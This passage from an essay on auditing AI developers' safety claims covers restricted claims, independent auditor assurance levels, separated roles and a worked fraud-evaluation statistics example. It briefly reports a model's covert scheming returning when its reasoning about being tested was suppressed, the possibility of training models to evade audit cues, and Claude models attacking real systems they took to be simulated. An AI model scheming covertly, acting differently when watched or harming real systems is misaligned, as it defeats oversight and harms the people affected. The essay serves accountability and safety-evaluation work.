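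Vishwarupe and colleagues applied this to work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, on training a model not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but covert behaviour increased again when researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about whether it was being tested. The restricted claim is that training reduced covert behaviour under the reported conditions, and that this result cannot by itself show a stable reduction in ordinary use.

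This would prevent the author of a system card from reporting a test score and then writing about the model's behaviour in the world, which is one of the easiest ways to exaggerate. But a developer could still reword its claim until it passes, a practice called "restricted-claim shopping". The audit report therefore prints the original and restricted claims side by side. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that readers still have to notice that the new claim is weaker.

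Vishwarupe and colleagues are more worried about who decides what counts as ordinary use. A developer might define it as polite customers asking for help with their code, and find no difference from the tests. If the developer alone sets the definition, they warn, the audit risks becoming compliance theatre and will authorise "whatever the developer was already prepared to authorise". They want outsiders to be able to challenge the definition, and auditors to disclose what share of the original tasks they reran. They also acknowledge that a developer could train its model to ignore the particular clues an audit looks for.

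The paper applies TRACE only to published accounts of three past cases, so nobody yet knows how well it works in a live audit. TRACE may also help little with the worst dangers. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that scenarios written to provoke bad behaviour often have no equivalent in ordinary use, and many tests for catastrophic risk use such scenarios. An auditor could honestly answer "undetermined", but an executive would still have to decide whether to release the model. Auditors also cannot assume that tests always make a model look better. In Anthropic's security incidents, Claude models attacked real systems partly because they treated those systems as simulated.

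### Separating the roles

All these procedures work better if the person who wants the verdict doesn't carry them out alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' safety claims and assess their practices. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models and makes decisions, because a safe-looking model can still cause harm in a badly run organisation.

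Brundage and colleagues would add four AI Assurance Levels to the disclosures that STREAM and Audit Cards ask for. The levels tell readers how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. Auditors take progressively less for granted at levels 3 and 4, and at level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

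Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and METR's reliance on Anthropic's good faith supports this. For now, even a favourable audit cannot fully rule out deception, but readers could at least learn this from a published level.

The proposal also covers the auditors' own incentives. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that such changes would make auditors more honest. Auditors would choose their own criteria, so the developer could not pick an easy test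 and have an outsider confirm the score. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might see only a summary or a redacted report, while the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would see the full report.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and suggest a further body to audit the auditors. The arrangement would be expensive, and few people are qualified to staff it. Several of the paper's many authors also work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from more demand for audits. This gives them an incentive to advocate for audits, though it is no reason to reject the proposal.

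Different people could write each part of a single document. Testers would run an approved plan and report the results without drawing any conclusion about safety. The developer's safety team would write the argument. An outsider who gains nothing from the release, and who can see the same evidence, would write the strongest objection. An executive with no responsibility for sales would then make the decision and sign it.

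When the work is divided, everyone may assume that somebody else has checked it, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case. Each unanswered objection therefore needs a named person who must resolve it or accept the risk.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer tests whether its new model will help people commit fraud. It has set a limit of 5% on the share of tasks that the model may complete. The model completes 6 of 200, and the developer writes in its system card:

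"In our fraud evaluation, the model completed just 3% of tasks, well below the limit."

The score is correct, but "well below" is an inference that the score doesn't support. The model's true rate, meaning the share it would complete over a very large number of similar tasks, could be higher or lower than 3%. A common way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

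Here p is the observed rate of 0.03, n is the 200 tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. The interval is about 1.4% to 6.4%, which includes the limit. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the model would still complete six or fewer tasks about 12% of the time.

The table shows how the developer could present the same result while keeping the evidence, the argument and the decision separate. All the details are invented.

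| Part | Who writes it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence record | Testers | The release version of the model, with its public safeguards on, tried each of 200 fraud-assistance tasks once. It completed 6 (3%; 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%). We excluded no tasks and ran no other version of this test. |
| Prior rule | Developer and outside reviewer, two months before the test | The model passes if the whole interval is below 5% and fails if the whole interval is above 5%. Any other result is undecided. The testers may then add 300 new tasks, once, and must count all 500 together. |
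| Inference | Safety team | The model's rate is probably below 5%, but the test does not rule out a higher one. Under the rule, the result is undecided. |
| Strongest objection | Outside critic | A fraudster can try again. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance, two attempts would succeed 5.9% of the time. |
| Decision | Executive with no sales responsibility | The release will wait for the 300 extra tasks. They will not answer the objection about repeated attempts, so the testers will also run a version that allows ten attempts. The outside reviewer will set the limit for that version before it starts. |

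A reader who disagrees with the decision can now say which part they dispute. They might accept the test but think 5% too generous, or accept the rule but doubt that the tasks resemble real fraud. Because the rule was set in advance, the developer also can't keep adding small batches of tasks until the interval happens to fall below 5%. After the one permitted extension, the model can pass only if it has completed no more than 15 of the 500 tasks, including at most nine of the new ones.

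The rule is hard on developers. With 200 tasks, the model passes only if it completes three or fewer. A model with a true rate of 3%, well within the limit, would pass only about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 86% of the time. A developer confident in its model therefore has a good reason to pay for a larger test from the start. It might also press the reviewer for a looser rule, but it would have to do so before anyone knew the score.

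The table is also much longer than the sentence it replaces, and a system card that used one for every test would be unreadable. A developer could use the full table for the few results on which the release depends and list the others in an appendix. The outside reviewer should choose those few results when approving the plan, because a developer that chose after seeing the scores could leave its worst result in the appendix.
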